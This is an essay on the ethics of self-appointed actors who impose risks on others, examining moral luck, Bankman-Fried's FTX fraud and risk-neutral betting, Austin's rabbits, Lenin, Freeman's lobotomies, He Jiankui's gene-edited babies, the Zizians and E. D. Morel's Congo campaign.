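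Few people who experiment on themselves seem to die from it. In "Self-Experimentation and Its Role in Medical Research" (2012), the American cardiologist Allen Weisse counted 465 documented cases, eight of which (1.7%) ended in the experimenter's death. The true rate is uncertain, because doctors are more likely to write up experiments that produce something interesting, while a death is hard to hide. But even if the rate were ten times higher, those who died would have chosen the risk themselves.

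The biologist can't test a gene drive on her own body. She could move to the village with her children before the release. That would give her a strong reason to be careful and show the villagers that she believed in the plan, but they would still be taking a risk she had chosen for them.

### Moral luck

Suppose two biologists have the same evidence and take the same gamble. One ends malaria in her region, and the other causes an epidemic. People will celebrate the first and put the second on trial. In a pair of 1976 papers, Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called cases like this "moral luck", because moral judgement depends on outcomes the agent didn't control.

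Williams imagined a painter, loosely based on Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to live on a Pacific island because he thinks he can become a great artist there. Williams argued that only success could justify the choice, so the painter can't know whether he was justified until he sees how his work turns out. If an injury on the journey ends his career, he never learns whether the project was a mistake, but if he paints for years and the pictures are bad, he was wrong to think he could become a great artist, which was supposed to justify leaving.

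Williams limited how far success can justify such a gamble. He said that even a successful Gauguin might be unable to justify himself to the family he had left, who would still have reason to reproach him. Nagel replied that in that case the justification isn't a moral one. If success decides how Gauguin feels about his life but doesn't let him justify himself to the people he hurt, then his deepest feelings about it are not moral.

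Williams's other example was a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which no bystander feels. Friends will rightly tell him he isn't to blame, but they would think less of him if he agreed too quickly. He may want to do something for the parents, though he knows nothing he does will be enough.

Nagel imagined a slightly negligent driver, perhaps one who hadn't had his brakes checked. If no child runs into the road, the driver has little to reproach himself with. If one does and is killed, he will blame himself for the death, although he was equally careless either way. Nagel saw the same problem in politics. If the American Revolution had failed in a bloodbath, Jefferson and Washington would still have made a noble attempt, but they would have had to blame themselves for what they had brought on their compatriots.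 Nagel thought people were committed both to judging others only for what they control and to judging them by how things turn out, and he didn't think anyone could reconcile the two.

Luck affects what a self-appointed hero must answer for and try to repair. It doesn't affect whether she was entitled to take the risk, because that depended on what she knew and whose lives she was risking. People treat these as one question when they assign blame, so it helps to separate them. Two equally careless drivers, for example, have shown the same disregard for others, but if one of them hits a child, that driver owes the child's parents things that the other driver owes nobody.

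Success can still be evidence of how well someone made a decision that nobody observed. Suppose half of all lone actors plan carefully and succeed 80% of the time, while the other half are reckless and succeed 40% of the time. Someone who hears only that a plan succeeded should raise the probability that the actor was careful from 50% to 67%. But if they already know that the actor was reckless, they should conclude only that she was lucky.

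### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried started a trading firm, Alameda Research, and then founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019. He said he was making money to give it away. 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on careers that do good, introduced him to its listeners in 2022 as the biggest single source of funding committed to effective altruism and to projects for the long-term future. It withdrew its endorsement that November.

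Sam Bankman-Fried told the economist Tyler Cowen in January 2022 that he could see ways to spend billions of dollars a year extremely effectively, and that preparing for pandemics was among the causes that excited him most (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, 2022). He agreed with Cowen's suggestion that effective altruists were short of people who make things happen. He said they needed someone who would do "whatever it takes" and would think, "I'm not allowed to blame anyone else for failing," much like Harry in his speech to Hermione.

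Customers had deposited money with FTX to trade. Bankman-Fried assured them that it was safe while he moved it to Alameda. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*, the appeal judges found that he had spent it on property, political contributions and investments, and prosecutors said that he had also used it to cover Alameda's losses. In November 2022 customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, FTX couldn't pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy within days. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* reports that the trial court found losses of more than $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders.

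Three of Sam Bankman-Fried's deputies pleaded guilty and testified against him. In November 2023 a jury convicted him on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $11 billion. He is eligible for release in 2044.

How far Bankman-Fried believed in his mission is uncertain. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and was one of the three, told the jury he had said that rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" had no place in his ethics, and that the only rule that mattered was to do the most good. She had reason to please the prosecutors. Kaplan thought that Bankman-Fried knew what he was doing was wrong and had "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught". If so, he may have been an ordinary fraudster with an unusually persuasive story. Whatever his motives, his customers lost access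 to the same money, and he broke the limits that defenders of heroic responsibility set, which forbid stealing.

In September 2026, Bankman-Fried asked the US Supreme Court to overturn his conviction. According to The Block's *Sam Bankman-Fried asks Supreme Court to overturn fraud conviction* (2026), he argues in his petition that FTX always had more than enough assets to repay customers, and that they have since received their money with substantial interest. He says the trial was unfair because prosecutors could suggest to the jury that customers had lost heavily, while he couldn't show that they would get their money back.

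FTX (2026), now under new managers, announced a fifth round of repayments, of about $900 million, for 31 July. But Exame's *Magnata fundador da FTX pede que Suprema Corte dos EUA revise sua* (2026) explains that many groups of customers have recovered the full value of their claims only as measured in November 2022, when cryptocurrency prices were very low. A customer with one bitcoin had a claim of about $17,000. When repayments began in February 2025, she might have received about $20,000 including interest, but a bitcoin then cost over $90,000. Some customers who couldn't wait had sold their claims in 2023 for less than 20 cents on the dollar, so the full repayment went to the investors who bought them.

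FTX's customers also recovered some of their money through luck. White, in *Second Circuit rejects Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal*, notes that some of FTX's investments did very well after it collapsed, especially its stake in Anthropic. FTX had bought that stake for $500 million, and the new managers sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. If the boom in artificial intelligence had come a few years later, customers would have recovered less, even though Bankman-Fried's conduct would have been the same.

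On 12 June 2026 the appeals court's three judges unanimously upheld Bankman-Fried's conviction. They ruled that he had defrauded customers as soon as he transferred their money, however firmly he believed he could return it, and that any later rise in the value of what he bought with it was irrelevant. At the hearing, White reports, one judge had pointed out that the case was about whether customers' money was available to them as he had promised, not whether FTX owned enough on paper. That seems right morally as well. If a neighbour secretly takes my savings to a casino and wins, he has still decided for me that I should gamble. Bankman-Fried may have a point about what the jury should have heard, but it wouldn't give him the right to risk his customers' money.

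The Supreme Court accepts very few such petitions, and the government had until 16 November to respond to this one, according to EconoTimes' *Bankman-Fried's $11.02 Billion Forfeiture Stands Apart From FTX Payouts* (2026). Bankman-Fried also argues in the petition that the forfeiture is an excessive fine, partly because it could stop him from supporting himself after prison. Nobody expects him to pay $11 billion. The FTX repayments come from the bankruptcy, which is separate from the criminal case, and his prison term does not increase them.

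The charities he supported lost money as well. Some of the people he had promised grants never received them, and Effective Ventures, the parent organisation of 80,000 Hours, agreed in 2023 to return the $26.8 million it had received from FTX in 2022. In *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism*, Schliesser (2024) criticises the movement for going "all in" on Bankman-Fried, and worries that the careers people pursue in order to give may themselves harm the world's poorest people. FTX shows that such a career can do great harm, but most people who earn to give donate part of their own salary, not customers' money.

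### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried had told Cowen that someone who wants to maximise total well-being should be neutral about risk, caring only about a gamble's expected value, which is the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. Cowen asked whether he would take a bet with a 51% chance that a second Earth appears somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing it double or nothing.

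Bankman-Fried first checked that the two Earths would not interact, since people from one might have settled the other anyway. He also wondered how anyone could know that the offer was real. Treating it as hypothetical, he defended continuing to play. When Cowen asked whether repeated play wouldn't lead to nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

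Each round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02, so a single round looks slightly favourable. After *n* rounds the expected value is 1.02^n Earths, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51^n.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every round succeeds | Expected number of Earths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 26% | 4 | 1.04 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
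| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After ten rounds, the expected value is up 22%, but the chance of having anything left is about one in 840. If 840 worlds each played ten rounds, about one would end up with 1,024 Earths and the others would be gone, for an average of 1.22 Earths per world.

A player who maximizes expected value will always play another round, because each one raises it by 2%. But someone who never stops is certain to lose everything, which makes this the worst policy available. Cowen was alluding to this when he mentioned the St Petersburg paradox, an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin game with an infinite expected payout that nobody would pay much to play. *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024), a post on Marginal Revolution, the blog Cowen co-writes, returned to the exchange in the month that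 Kaplan sentenced Bankman-Fried.

Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried had talked of being willing to flip a coin that might destroy the world, as long as the world would be more than twice as good if he won. Her testimony suggests a link between the thought experiment about universes and how he ran FTX, though the thought experiment alone doesn't prove one.

Risk neutrality can be sensible for a donor. A person who doubles her income usually benefits less from the second half than from the first, so she has reason to avoid big gambles. A donor fighting malaria has less reason to avoid them, because the second million dollars buys almost as many useful bed nets as the first. She can back a hundred risky projects and expect the successes to outweigh the failures. But this depends on making many separate bets, none of which can ruin her, whereas Cowen's player stakes everything each time.

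Expected value calculations also add up gains and losses regardless of who receives them. If Cowen's bet fails, everyone now alive disappears, and if it succeeds, most of the benefit goes to people on another Earth who would otherwise not have existed. Rawls objected that utilitarians treat a whole society as if it were one person, who may reasonably accept a loss today for a larger gain tomorrow. In Cowen's bet, the people who would disappear are not the ones who would gain, and nobody asked for their consent.

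Even a gambler who uses only her own money shouldn't stake all of it at these odds if she means to keep playing. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly worked out how much to stake on repeated favourable bets to make a fortune grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet, the share to stake is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, which here is 2%. A donor who staked 2% of her money each time could lose ten bets in a row and still have 82% of it to give away. Bankman-Fried wrote on Twitter in 2020 that he would bet much more than Kelly's formula recommends, because the good he could do rose almost in proportion to his wealth.

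## Cases in which self-appointed actors caused harm

FTX's customers recovered at least part of their losses. The people harmed in five other well-known cases mostly fared worse. Because these cases are famous for going badly, nobody can use them to estimate how often acting alone ends badly, but they help explain what goes wrong.

### Thomas Austin's rabbits

Thomas Austin, a wealthy settler in the Australian colony of Victoria, wanted rabbits to hunt on Barwon Park, his estate near Geelong, so he asked his family in Somerset to send some. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) quotes a relative's account that the family could find only six young wild rabbits, so they added seven grey ones that villagers kept in hutches. The animals evidently bred on the 80-day voyage, because 24 landed in Melbourne on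 Christmas Day 1859. By 1865 Austin was telling a local newspaper that he had killed 20,000 rabbits on his estate.

Austin wasn't trying to right a wrong, so he wasn't a hero in Harry's sense. But his release of rabbits was as large an action as the biologist's would be. It affected most of a continent, nobody could reverse it, and he didn't consult the people who would have to live with it. He didn't need permission, since colonists often imported British animals to make Australia more like home.

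The rabbits spread by about 100 kilometres a year and reached the west coast by 1906. The National Museum of Australia puts their number at 600 million by the late 1940s. Austin died in 1871, before most of the damage. Other landowners bore much of the cost, and some abandoned their farms. *Australia's Rabbits* (McLennan, 2015) cites one pastoralist who reported in the early 1880s that rabbits had reduced his wool clip by 80%. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, estimates in *Rabbit Control* that rabbits still cost farmers about A$200 million a year and harm 322 threatened species.

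Austin had some reason to think a few rabbits were safe. Settlers had brought rabbits to mainland Australia more than 90 times since 1788, and according to records, at least 30% of these introductions were releases into the wild. Nearly all those rabbits had died out or stayed close to where they started. Austin is often quoted as saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but the quotation may not be authentic. Now I Know's *Down the Rabbit Hole* takes it from a modern government report.

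Alves and colleagues think Austin's rabbits succeeded because they were partly wild. Most earlier imports were tame breeds, some with floppy ears and fancy coats, and were poorly equipped to survive among predators. The researchers compared DNA from 187 rabbits, including 62 from mainland Australia. Of those 62, 57 belonged to a single group with both wild and domestic ancestors, spread across thousands of kilometres. The group's closest British relatives lived in south-west England, near the Austin family's home. Its genetic diversity fell with distance from Barwon Park, as expected if a few animals at a time kept founding new populations further out. The researchers traced the mainland rabbits' maternal lines to about five imported females.

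Nobody in 1859 could have done this analysis, but people knew that rabbits could overrun a place. The Greek geographer Strabo described an infestation in the Balearic Islands so bad that the inhabitants asked the Roman emperor for help. In the fifteenth century, settlers abandoned a village on Porto Santo, near Madeira, after the descendants of one pregnant doe overran it. Decades of uneventful imports to Australia were mostly evidence about tame rabbits, though they may have seemed a better guide to what would happen there than old stories about islands.

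When Austin's animals arrived, the *Geelong Advertiser* wanted him to keep his hares confined in case they became a pest, but it did not warn about the rabbits. Cooke and Munday, in an article for the campaign group Rabbit-Free Australia, report that the hares died of heat stress within a fortnight.

Researchers disagree about how much of the invasion to attribute to Austin. A 2019 genetic study concluded that Australia's rabbits came from several introductions. Alves and colleagues reply that the study lacked samples from the European and domestic source populations. Cooke and Munday think both studies leave large areas of the country unsampled. They also point out that Austin gave rabbits to his neighbours, who at first welcomed them for sport, and that colonists carried rabbits far ahead of their natural spread. Farmers helped the rabbits by expanding pasture and killing predators. Even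 without Austin, somebody else would probably have started an invasion soon. Some time after 1860 a Sydney landowner, Thomas Holt, released about sixty English wild rabbits, and by 1865 he had several thousand.

Australians have never managed to undo the release. They put up roughly 320,000 kilometres of fencing, but rabbits had already entered Western Australia by the time workers completed the state's fence in 1907. In 1950 scientists released the myxoma virus, which killed rabbits in huge numbers until the survivors' descendants became resistant. Rabbits later began to develop resistance to a second virus, and the Australian Department of Agriculture's *New national partnership to strengthen rabbit biocontrol* announces a search for another. In New Zealand, where some of the rabbits also descend from Austin's, farmers smuggled in the second virus in 1997 after their government refused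 to approve it.

### Lenin and the Constituent Assembly

Unlike Austin, Vladimir Lenin believed he was righting a great wrong. In *What Is to Be Done?* (1902) he argued that workers left to themselves would fight for better pay but wouldn't see that they had to overthrow capitalism. He thought socialists had to bring them that understanding from outside, and a disciplined vanguard party of professional revolutionaries had to lead them. He supported this with a long quotation from Karl Kautsky, then the leading Marxist theorist in Germany. The historian Lars Lih argues that later readers have exaggerated Lenin's distrust of workers, and that he expected them to respond eagerly. On either reading, Lenin thought his party understood workers' interests better than they did at the time.

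This resembles Raz's idea of authority as a service, but Raz thought people must be able to judge whether an authority serves them, and Lenin's theory made that difficult. The party could take workers' support as a sign that they understood their interests, and explain away any vote it lost by saying that they didn't understand them yet.

By the autumn of 1917 Russia's Provisional Government was still fighting an unpopular war and had postponed elections to a Constituent Assembly that would write a constitution. The Bolsheviks had won control of the soviets, or councils of workers and soldiers, in Petrograd and Moscow, and their leader, Lenin, pressed them to seize power immediately. Two other Bolshevik leaders, Grigory Zinoviev and Lev Kamenev, voted against this because they thought an uprising meant gambling everything when the party could gain strength through the coming elections. The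 Bolsheviks took Petrograd on 7 November. Ten days later several members of the new government resigned over its refusal to share power with other socialist parties, warning that a purely Bolshevik government could survive only by political terror.

The elections went ahead that month. The Bolsheviks won about a quarter of the vote, while the Socialist Revolutionaries, who were strongest among the peasants, won around 40%. Lenin had a serious argument for disregarding this result. The Socialist Revolutionaries had split after drawing up their lists of candidates, so peasants couldn't choose between the wing that supported his government and the wing that opposed it. He also argued that soviets were more democratic than any parliament. The Assembly met on 18 January 1918 and refused to endorse the government's programme. Guards sent the members home before dawn the next day, and the government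 dissolved it. Troops had already shot dead several people marching in support of the Assembly.

Rosa Luxemburg, a Polish-German Marxist, answered Lenin's argument in *The Russian Revolution*, which she wrote in a German prison in 1918. She admired the Bolsheviks for daring to act but wrote that they should have called new elections straight away if the Assembly no longer reflected what people wanted. She predicted that public life would die without elections, a free press and open debate, and that a few dozen leaders would rule while selected workers came to meetings to applaud them. Kautsky argued in *The Dictatorship of the Proletariat* (1918) that socialism was impossible without democracy and that minority rule would lead to civil war. Lenin replied with a pamphlet calling him a renegade.

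Luxemburg's essay wasn't published until 1922, after her murder, so Lenin can't be blamed for ignoring it in 1918. But she had criticised his plans for a centralised party in print in 1904, and his own colleagues had just resigned over the same danger. His claim about soviets also looks weaker given what followed. In the spring of 1918, other socialists won soviet elections in many provincial cities, and the Bolsheviks disbanded some of those soviets. In 1921, sailors at the Kronstadt naval base, once among the party's strongest supporters, demanded free elections to the soviets, and the government sent the army to crush them.

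The workers and peasants in whose name Lenin ruled bore most of the harm. Fighting, hunger and disease killed several million people during the civil war, and the new political police executed at least tens of thousands. Russians didn't vote in another competitive national election until 1989.

Historians disagree about how much of this to blame on Lenin. The Provisional Government was already collapsing, and his opponents in the civil war also killed on a huge scale, including in massacres of Jews. The Assembly had no army and might not have lasted anyway. Richard Pipes described the seizure of power in October as a coup by a small group of conspirators, while Alexander Rabinowitch stressed how much popular support the Bolsheviks had in Petrograd. Lenin was more clearly responsible for the decision to launch the uprising. Leon Trotsky, who did much of the organising, later wrote that without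 Lenin there would have been no October Revolution. Lenin also drafted the decree that dissolved the Assembly. He lived modestly, so greed is a poor explanation, but he and his party would have lost power if they had accepted the election result.

### Walter Freeman's lobotomies

In the 1930s, American mental hospitals were badly overcrowded, and doctors had no effective treatment for most patients. Walter Freeman, a neurologist who directed laboratories at one such hospital in Washington, thought that mental illness had physical causes and that surgery could relieve it. In 1935, the Portuguese neurologist Egas Moniz began operating on patients' frontal lobes. Freeman adapted the operation to cut the connections between the frontal lobes and the thalamus, a structure deeper in the brain, and called it lobotomy. He had no surgical training, so in September 1936 he directed a neurosurgeon,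 James Watts, in the first lobotomy in the United States. The patient was Alice Hammatt, a housewife with anxiety, insomnia and depression.

By 1942 the two men had operated on more than 200 people. They reported that 63% had improved, 23% were unchanged and 14% were worse. These figures are weak evidence, because Freeman and Watts had a stake in the operation and didn't compare their patients with similar patients who hadn't undergone it. Some patients improve without treatment, and a doctor could count a patient as better because she had stopped causing trouble on the ward. Freeman had also seen how badly the operation could go, because in 1941 he and Watts had operated on Rosemary Kennedy, the 23-year-old sister of the future president, and left her permanently disabled.

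Freeman then made the operation faster. From 1946 he pushed an instrument like an ice pick above the patient's eyeball, hammered it through the thin bone behind and swept it sideways through the brain. He made patients unconscious with electric shocks, so he didn't need an anaesthetist or an operating theatre, and he taught the method to psychiatrists who weren't surgeons. He travelled from hospital to hospital and usually operated without gloves or a mask. In West Virginia in 1952 he operated on 228 people in about two weeks.

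Watts was disgusted that Freeman had turned brain surgery into an office procedure, and ended their partnership. Other doctors had objected earlier. The superintendent of Freeman's own hospital had refused to let him operate on its patients. In 1949 Nolan Lewis, who directed the New York State Psychiatric Institute, asked whether quietening a patient was the same as curing her, and suggested that the operation mainly made life easier for the nurses. But that same year Moniz, whom Freeman had nominated, won a Nobel Prize, and Freeman could reasonably feel that the medical profession supported him.

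Freeman operated on as many as 4,000 people in 23 states, about 2,500 of them by the new method. Estimates of the deaths vary widely. According to one, up to 100 patients died of bleeding in the brain, or 2.5% of 4,000. According to another, about 15% died from the operation, or 600 patients. The lower estimate counts only deaths from bleeding, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. In Iowa in 1951, Freeman paused to photograph a patient with the instrument in place, as he usually did. The instrument slipped deeper into the brain and killed the patient.

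The patients bore nearly all the harm, and often someone else had consented for them. Walter Freeman lobotomized Howard Dully in 1960, when Dully was 12, at his stepmother's urging. Surgeons could not repair the brain connections Freeman cut, and many other patients had to relearn how to eat and use the toilet.

Doctors in the United States began using chlorpromazine, the first effective drug for psychosis, in 1954, so by the time Freeman operated on Dully he could no longer say that patients had no alternative. He kept performing lobotomies until February 1967, when Helen Mortensen died of a brain haemorrhage after he operated on her for the third time, and her hospital stopped him from operating. In 1972, the year he died, he was still arguing that lobotomy reduced antisocial behaviour better than drugs did.

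Freeman does not seem to have done it for money. He gave most of his travelling demonstrations free and kept in touch with former patients, visiting them for years. In 1957 he wrote that he was pleased when one of them sent him a wedding or baby announcement. He plainly enjoyed the attention too. The cards and visits probably misled him, because the patients who wrote to him were the ones who had done well enough to write.

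Freeman was also less of a lone actor than his reputation suggests. He was a professor, he helped found the American board that certifies psychiatrists and neurologists, and hospitals invited him in. Doctors in the United States performed roughly 40,000 to 50,000 lobotomies, and Freeman did fewer than one in ten of them himself. Some surgeons would certainly have adopted Moniz's operation without him, but it is much less likely that psychiatrists would have performed it with ice picks.

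### He Jiankui's edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. A third child, from another couple, was born the following year. He Jiankui said he wanted to make the children resistant to HIV. The virus usually enters cells by attaching to a protein encoded by the gene CCR5, and people who inherit two disabled copies of that gene rarely catch HIV. The fathers in his project had HIV and the mothers didn't.

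The children didn't need the editing to be born without HIV, because clinics can already wash the virus from a father's sperm. The editing might have given them some protection later in life, when they could also have protected themselves in ordinary ways. Even that benefit was doubtful, because neither twin had the natural mutation that protects people, and the new mutations had never been tested in a living person. One twin still had an unaltered copy of the gene, CCR5, so she probably gained no protection, yet the team implanted her embryo anyway. The editing appeared to have affected only some of the twins' cells, and it may have made unintended changes elsewhere in their DNA. Disabling CCR5 also seems to make West Nile virus more dangerous.

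The parents agreed to take part, but on poor terms, and the children had no say. The consent form described an "AIDS vaccine development project" and denied responsibility if the editing damaged other genes. Couples who left the study after the embryos were implanted would have to repay its costs. Chinese rules kept people with HIV from using fertility clinics, so some couples may have seen the project as their only chance of fertility treatment.

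In 2015, the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to make such an attempt until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. He Jiankui told several American researchers about his plans. One of them, Matthew Porteus of Stanford University, later said he had firmly told He Jiankui that it was wrong to proceed. None of the researchers alerted the public or the Chinese authorities.

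Porteus's objection matters more because many other laboratories could have done the same thing. Avaz's *Kineski "doktor Frankenštajn" vjeruje da su ljudi sada spremni* quotes Benjamin Hurlbut, an American academic who has known He Jiankui for years, as saying that the technique wasn't especially complex and that the decision to implant the embryos was what mattered. *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that He Jiankui is still the only researcher known to have implanted edited embryos. This closely resembles the unilateralist's curse, since nearly everyone else who had the means judged that it was too soon.

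In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan for practising medicine illegally. It found that he and two colleagues had forged ethical approval and had acted for fame and profit. China later made it a crime to implant edited human embryos. The punishment may deter others, but it can't reverse the edits to the children's genes, which they may pass on to their own children. He Jiankui has said the children are healthy, but outsiders have no good way to check without intruding on their privacy.

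He came out of prison in 2022 and went back to research. Vesti.bg's *Китайският д-р Франкенщайн* summarises an interview with *The New York Times* in which he said he was studying Alzheimer's disease and Duchenne muscular dystrophy in Beijing, using only mice. The authorities have taken his passport, but he says a state-funded medical academy in Shenzhen has offered him a job. He doesn't apologise for the experiment. He thinks people weren't ready for it but are now, and cites a Chinese survey that found strong support for gene editing to prevent disease. But someone can support gene editing in general without supporting an experiment that gives a child new mutations for a doubtful benefit. The survey also doesn't address his decision to avoid proper review instead of trying to persuade the reviewers.

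Proper review doesn't always protect patients either. McCarthy describes the death of a young girl in a gene-editing trial at a leading hospital in Shanghai in 2025. The trial was meant to treat her own condition, and its edits couldn't pass to future generations. The hospital's ethics board concluded that her death was "definitely related" to the treatment, but neither the doctors nor their institutions made it public. Her parents say nobody warned them she might die. Joy Zhang, who studies science governance, finds this case more worrying than He Jiankui's because the researchers were established scientists at a prestigious university.

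### The Zizians

The Zizians are a small group that formed around Jack LaSota, a transgender woman and blogger known as Ziz. She had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area hoping to help prevent a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, and for a time belonged to the rationalist community there. AP's *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) describes the members as highly intelligent young computer scientists with radical beliefs about veganism, gender identity and AI, and links the group to six deaths. The courts have not yet decided much of what happened, so most of what follows is allegation.

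In November 2022, according to prosecutors, members of the group attacked their landlord, Curtis Lind, in Vallejo, California, after a dispute over unpaid rent. Lind shot and killed one of them, Emma Borhanian, and survived with severe injuries. The parents of another member, Michelle Zajko, were shot dead in Pennsylvania at the end of that year. In January 2025, Lind was stabbed to death before he could testify about the attack. Three days later, a Border Patrol agent, David Maland, and a member of the group, Felix Bauckholt, died in a shootout on a Vermont highway.

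Prosecutors have charged Teresa Youngblut with murdering Maland and are seeking the death penalty. She has pleaded not guilty. They have charged another member with killing Lind. Two more face murder and attempted murder charges over the 2022 attack, even though Lind fired the shot that killed Borhanian. *Zizian Death Cult Murder Trial Delayed Again* reports that their trial is tentatively set for January 2027, after long disputes about whether they are mentally fit to face it. *Zizian trans cult leader Jack LaSota to represent himself* reports that prosecutors charged Zajko in June 2026 with 15 felonies over her parents' deaths. Both reports are by Andy Ngo, who is openly hostile to the group, so they need confirmation.

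Nobody has charged LaSota with any of the killings. Moise (2026), in *Jack „Ziz” LaSota susține că este abuzat în închisoare*, reports that she has pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of illegally possessing guns and ammunition, which carries up to 15 years in prison. At a hearing on 12 November 2026 she asked to represent herself and said that other inmates had assaulted her and forced her into prostitution. She, Zajko and Daniel Blank were also due to be tried in Maryland in February 2026 on state trespassing, weapons and drug charges, but Ngo says the case stopped abruptly in August.

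LaSota's blog is the best evidence of how she reasoned. She considered killing animals for food a vast atrocity and thought very few people were truly good. She came to see organisations working on AI risk as corrupt, and in 2019 police arrested her and three others at a protest outside a rationalist event. She also wrote about decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose, and took from it the idea that someone should never give in to a threat, because people won't bother to threaten a person who is certain to resist.

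Fighting back to deter future threats has some merit, but it is very dangerous as a general rule. Suppose that giving in to a threat does 1 unit of harm and that fighting does 1,000, because somebody may die. A person who faces ten threats a year and gives in to all of them suffers 10 units of harm a year. Fighting every time would be better only if it reduced the threats from ten a year to fewer than one a century. Many demands also aren't threats that a reputation for fighting can deter. A landlord will want his rent and a police officer will stop a car even if they expect resistance, and each encounter may end in violence.

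Nobody has shown that this reasoning led to any of the killings. Mental illness, fear of arrest and loyalty to friends are possible explanations, and the members may not have agreed with everything LaSota wrote. The group's isolation is better documented. Members had broken with most of their former friends, and some lived together in trucks. Other rationalists had publicly warned about the group before the shootings in 2025, but members who already thought nearly everyone outside was corrupt had little reason to listen.

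### What went wrong

| Actor | Main cause of failure | Who objected | Who paid | Could anyone undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Austin | Factual error | Almost nobody | Farmers and wildlife | No |
| Lenin | Refusal to give up power after losing a vote | Party colleagues, other Marxists | Workers, peasants, opponents | Free elections returned after seven decades |
| Freeman | Factual error that he failed to check | His surgical partner, other doctors | Patients | No |
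| He Jiankui | Disregard of warnings and rules | Scientists he confided in | The three children | No |
| Zizians, if the charges are true | Values altered by isolation | Rationalists outside the group | Six dead, including two members | No |

Austin's case is the purest example of harm caused by factual error. Obituaries Australia's *Austin, Thomas (1815–1871)* reprints a notice that praises his kindness to rich and poor, and there is no reason to doubt it. Greater kindness would not have stopped him from releasing the rabbits. His desire for sport gave him a reason not to look too hard for dangers, but his neighbours wanted the sport too. The most useful question anyone could have asked him was how his rabbits differed from the earlier ones that had failed to spread.

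Freeman also began with a factual error, which was understandable in 1936. By the 1950s he had operated on more than a thousand people and could have compared them with similar patients who had not had the operation. Canadian doctors published such a comparison in 1964 and found that lobotomy had made patients no more likely to leave hospital. Freeman had tied his reputation to the operation, so he had a motive not to look for this result. An honest mistake can become a moral failure in this way without the person ever deciding to do wrong.

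It is harder to tell whether power changed Lenin's values. He had believed for at least fifteen years before taking power that his party knew best. But the Bolsheviks had attacked the Provisional Government for delaying the Constituent Assembly, and once in power they dissolved the Assembly when it stood in their way. Lenin probably wanted to keep power and used his old belief to justify the dissolution. If the Zizians did what prosecutors allege, isolation may have had a similar effect on them, because people who meet only those who agree with them don't get the usual signs that they have gone too far.

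Lenin, Freeman and He Jiankui all went ahead despite objections from people who shared their aims. Kamenev wanted socialism, Watts wanted to relieve mental illness, and Porteus was developing gene editing to treat disease. Objections from such critics are the most informative kind, because they probably reflect a problem with the plan rather than different values or dislike of the project. The principle of conformity also applies most clearly in these cases.

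None of these critics had a veto. Watts could only end the partnership, and Freeman then worked without the one colleague who was a trained surgeon. The commissars who resigned in November 1917 could no longer object from inside Lenin's government, which was more willing to use force without them, although most of them later came back. Porteus and the other scientists stayed silent, partly because they thought He Jiankui might have listened to them and partly because they didn't know whom to tell. An official body with the power to stop an experiment, and a well-known way to contact it, might have kept three children from being born with edited genes.

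## Successes, disputed cases and what systematic counts show

Defenders of self-appointed actors usually choose more favorable examples than Lenin and Freeman, including E. D. Morel, Stanislav Petrov and Ignaz Semmelweis. Each was right about something very important, but only Morel fully appointed himself, and Semmelweis never persuaded most of the doctors he needed to.

### E. D. Morel

In the late 1890s Morel was a clerk at Elder Dempster, a Liverpool firm that shipped cargo between Antwerp and the Congo Free State. King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the colony as his personal property. On visits to Antwerp, Morel noticed that the ships arrived full of rubber and ivory and went back carrying mainly guns and ammunition, with hardly any goods to trade for the rubber. He had never been to the Congo, but he concluded that Leopold's officials were forcing people there to work for nothing. He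 told the head of the firm, Alfred Jones, who was also Leopold's consul in Liverpool and did not want to lose the business. In 1901 Morel resigned and began to campaign full time.

In 1903 the House of Commons called on the British government to act, and the government sent its consul, Roger Casement, into the interior. Casement's report confirmed the abuses, and in 1904 he and Morel helped found the Congo Reform Association. A commission that Leopold himself appointed then confirmed much of what Casement had found. In 1908 the Belgian state took the colony away from the king.

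Like the biologist with her mosquitoes, Morel was self-appointed, since nobody had asked him to investigate one of his employer's most important customers. But he imposed almost nothing on anyone, because he published articles, organised meetings and pointed to shipping records that others could check, and governments decided what to do. If he had been wrong, Leopold could have refuted him, and Morel himself would have lost the most.

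He did more than anyone else to turn scattered reports into a movement that politicians couldn't ignore, though others had spoken out before him. The American writer George Washington Williams had published an open letter to Leopold in 1890, and missionaries had been sending home reports of mutilation and murder for years. His success was incomplete, since forced labour continued in other forms under Belgian rule.

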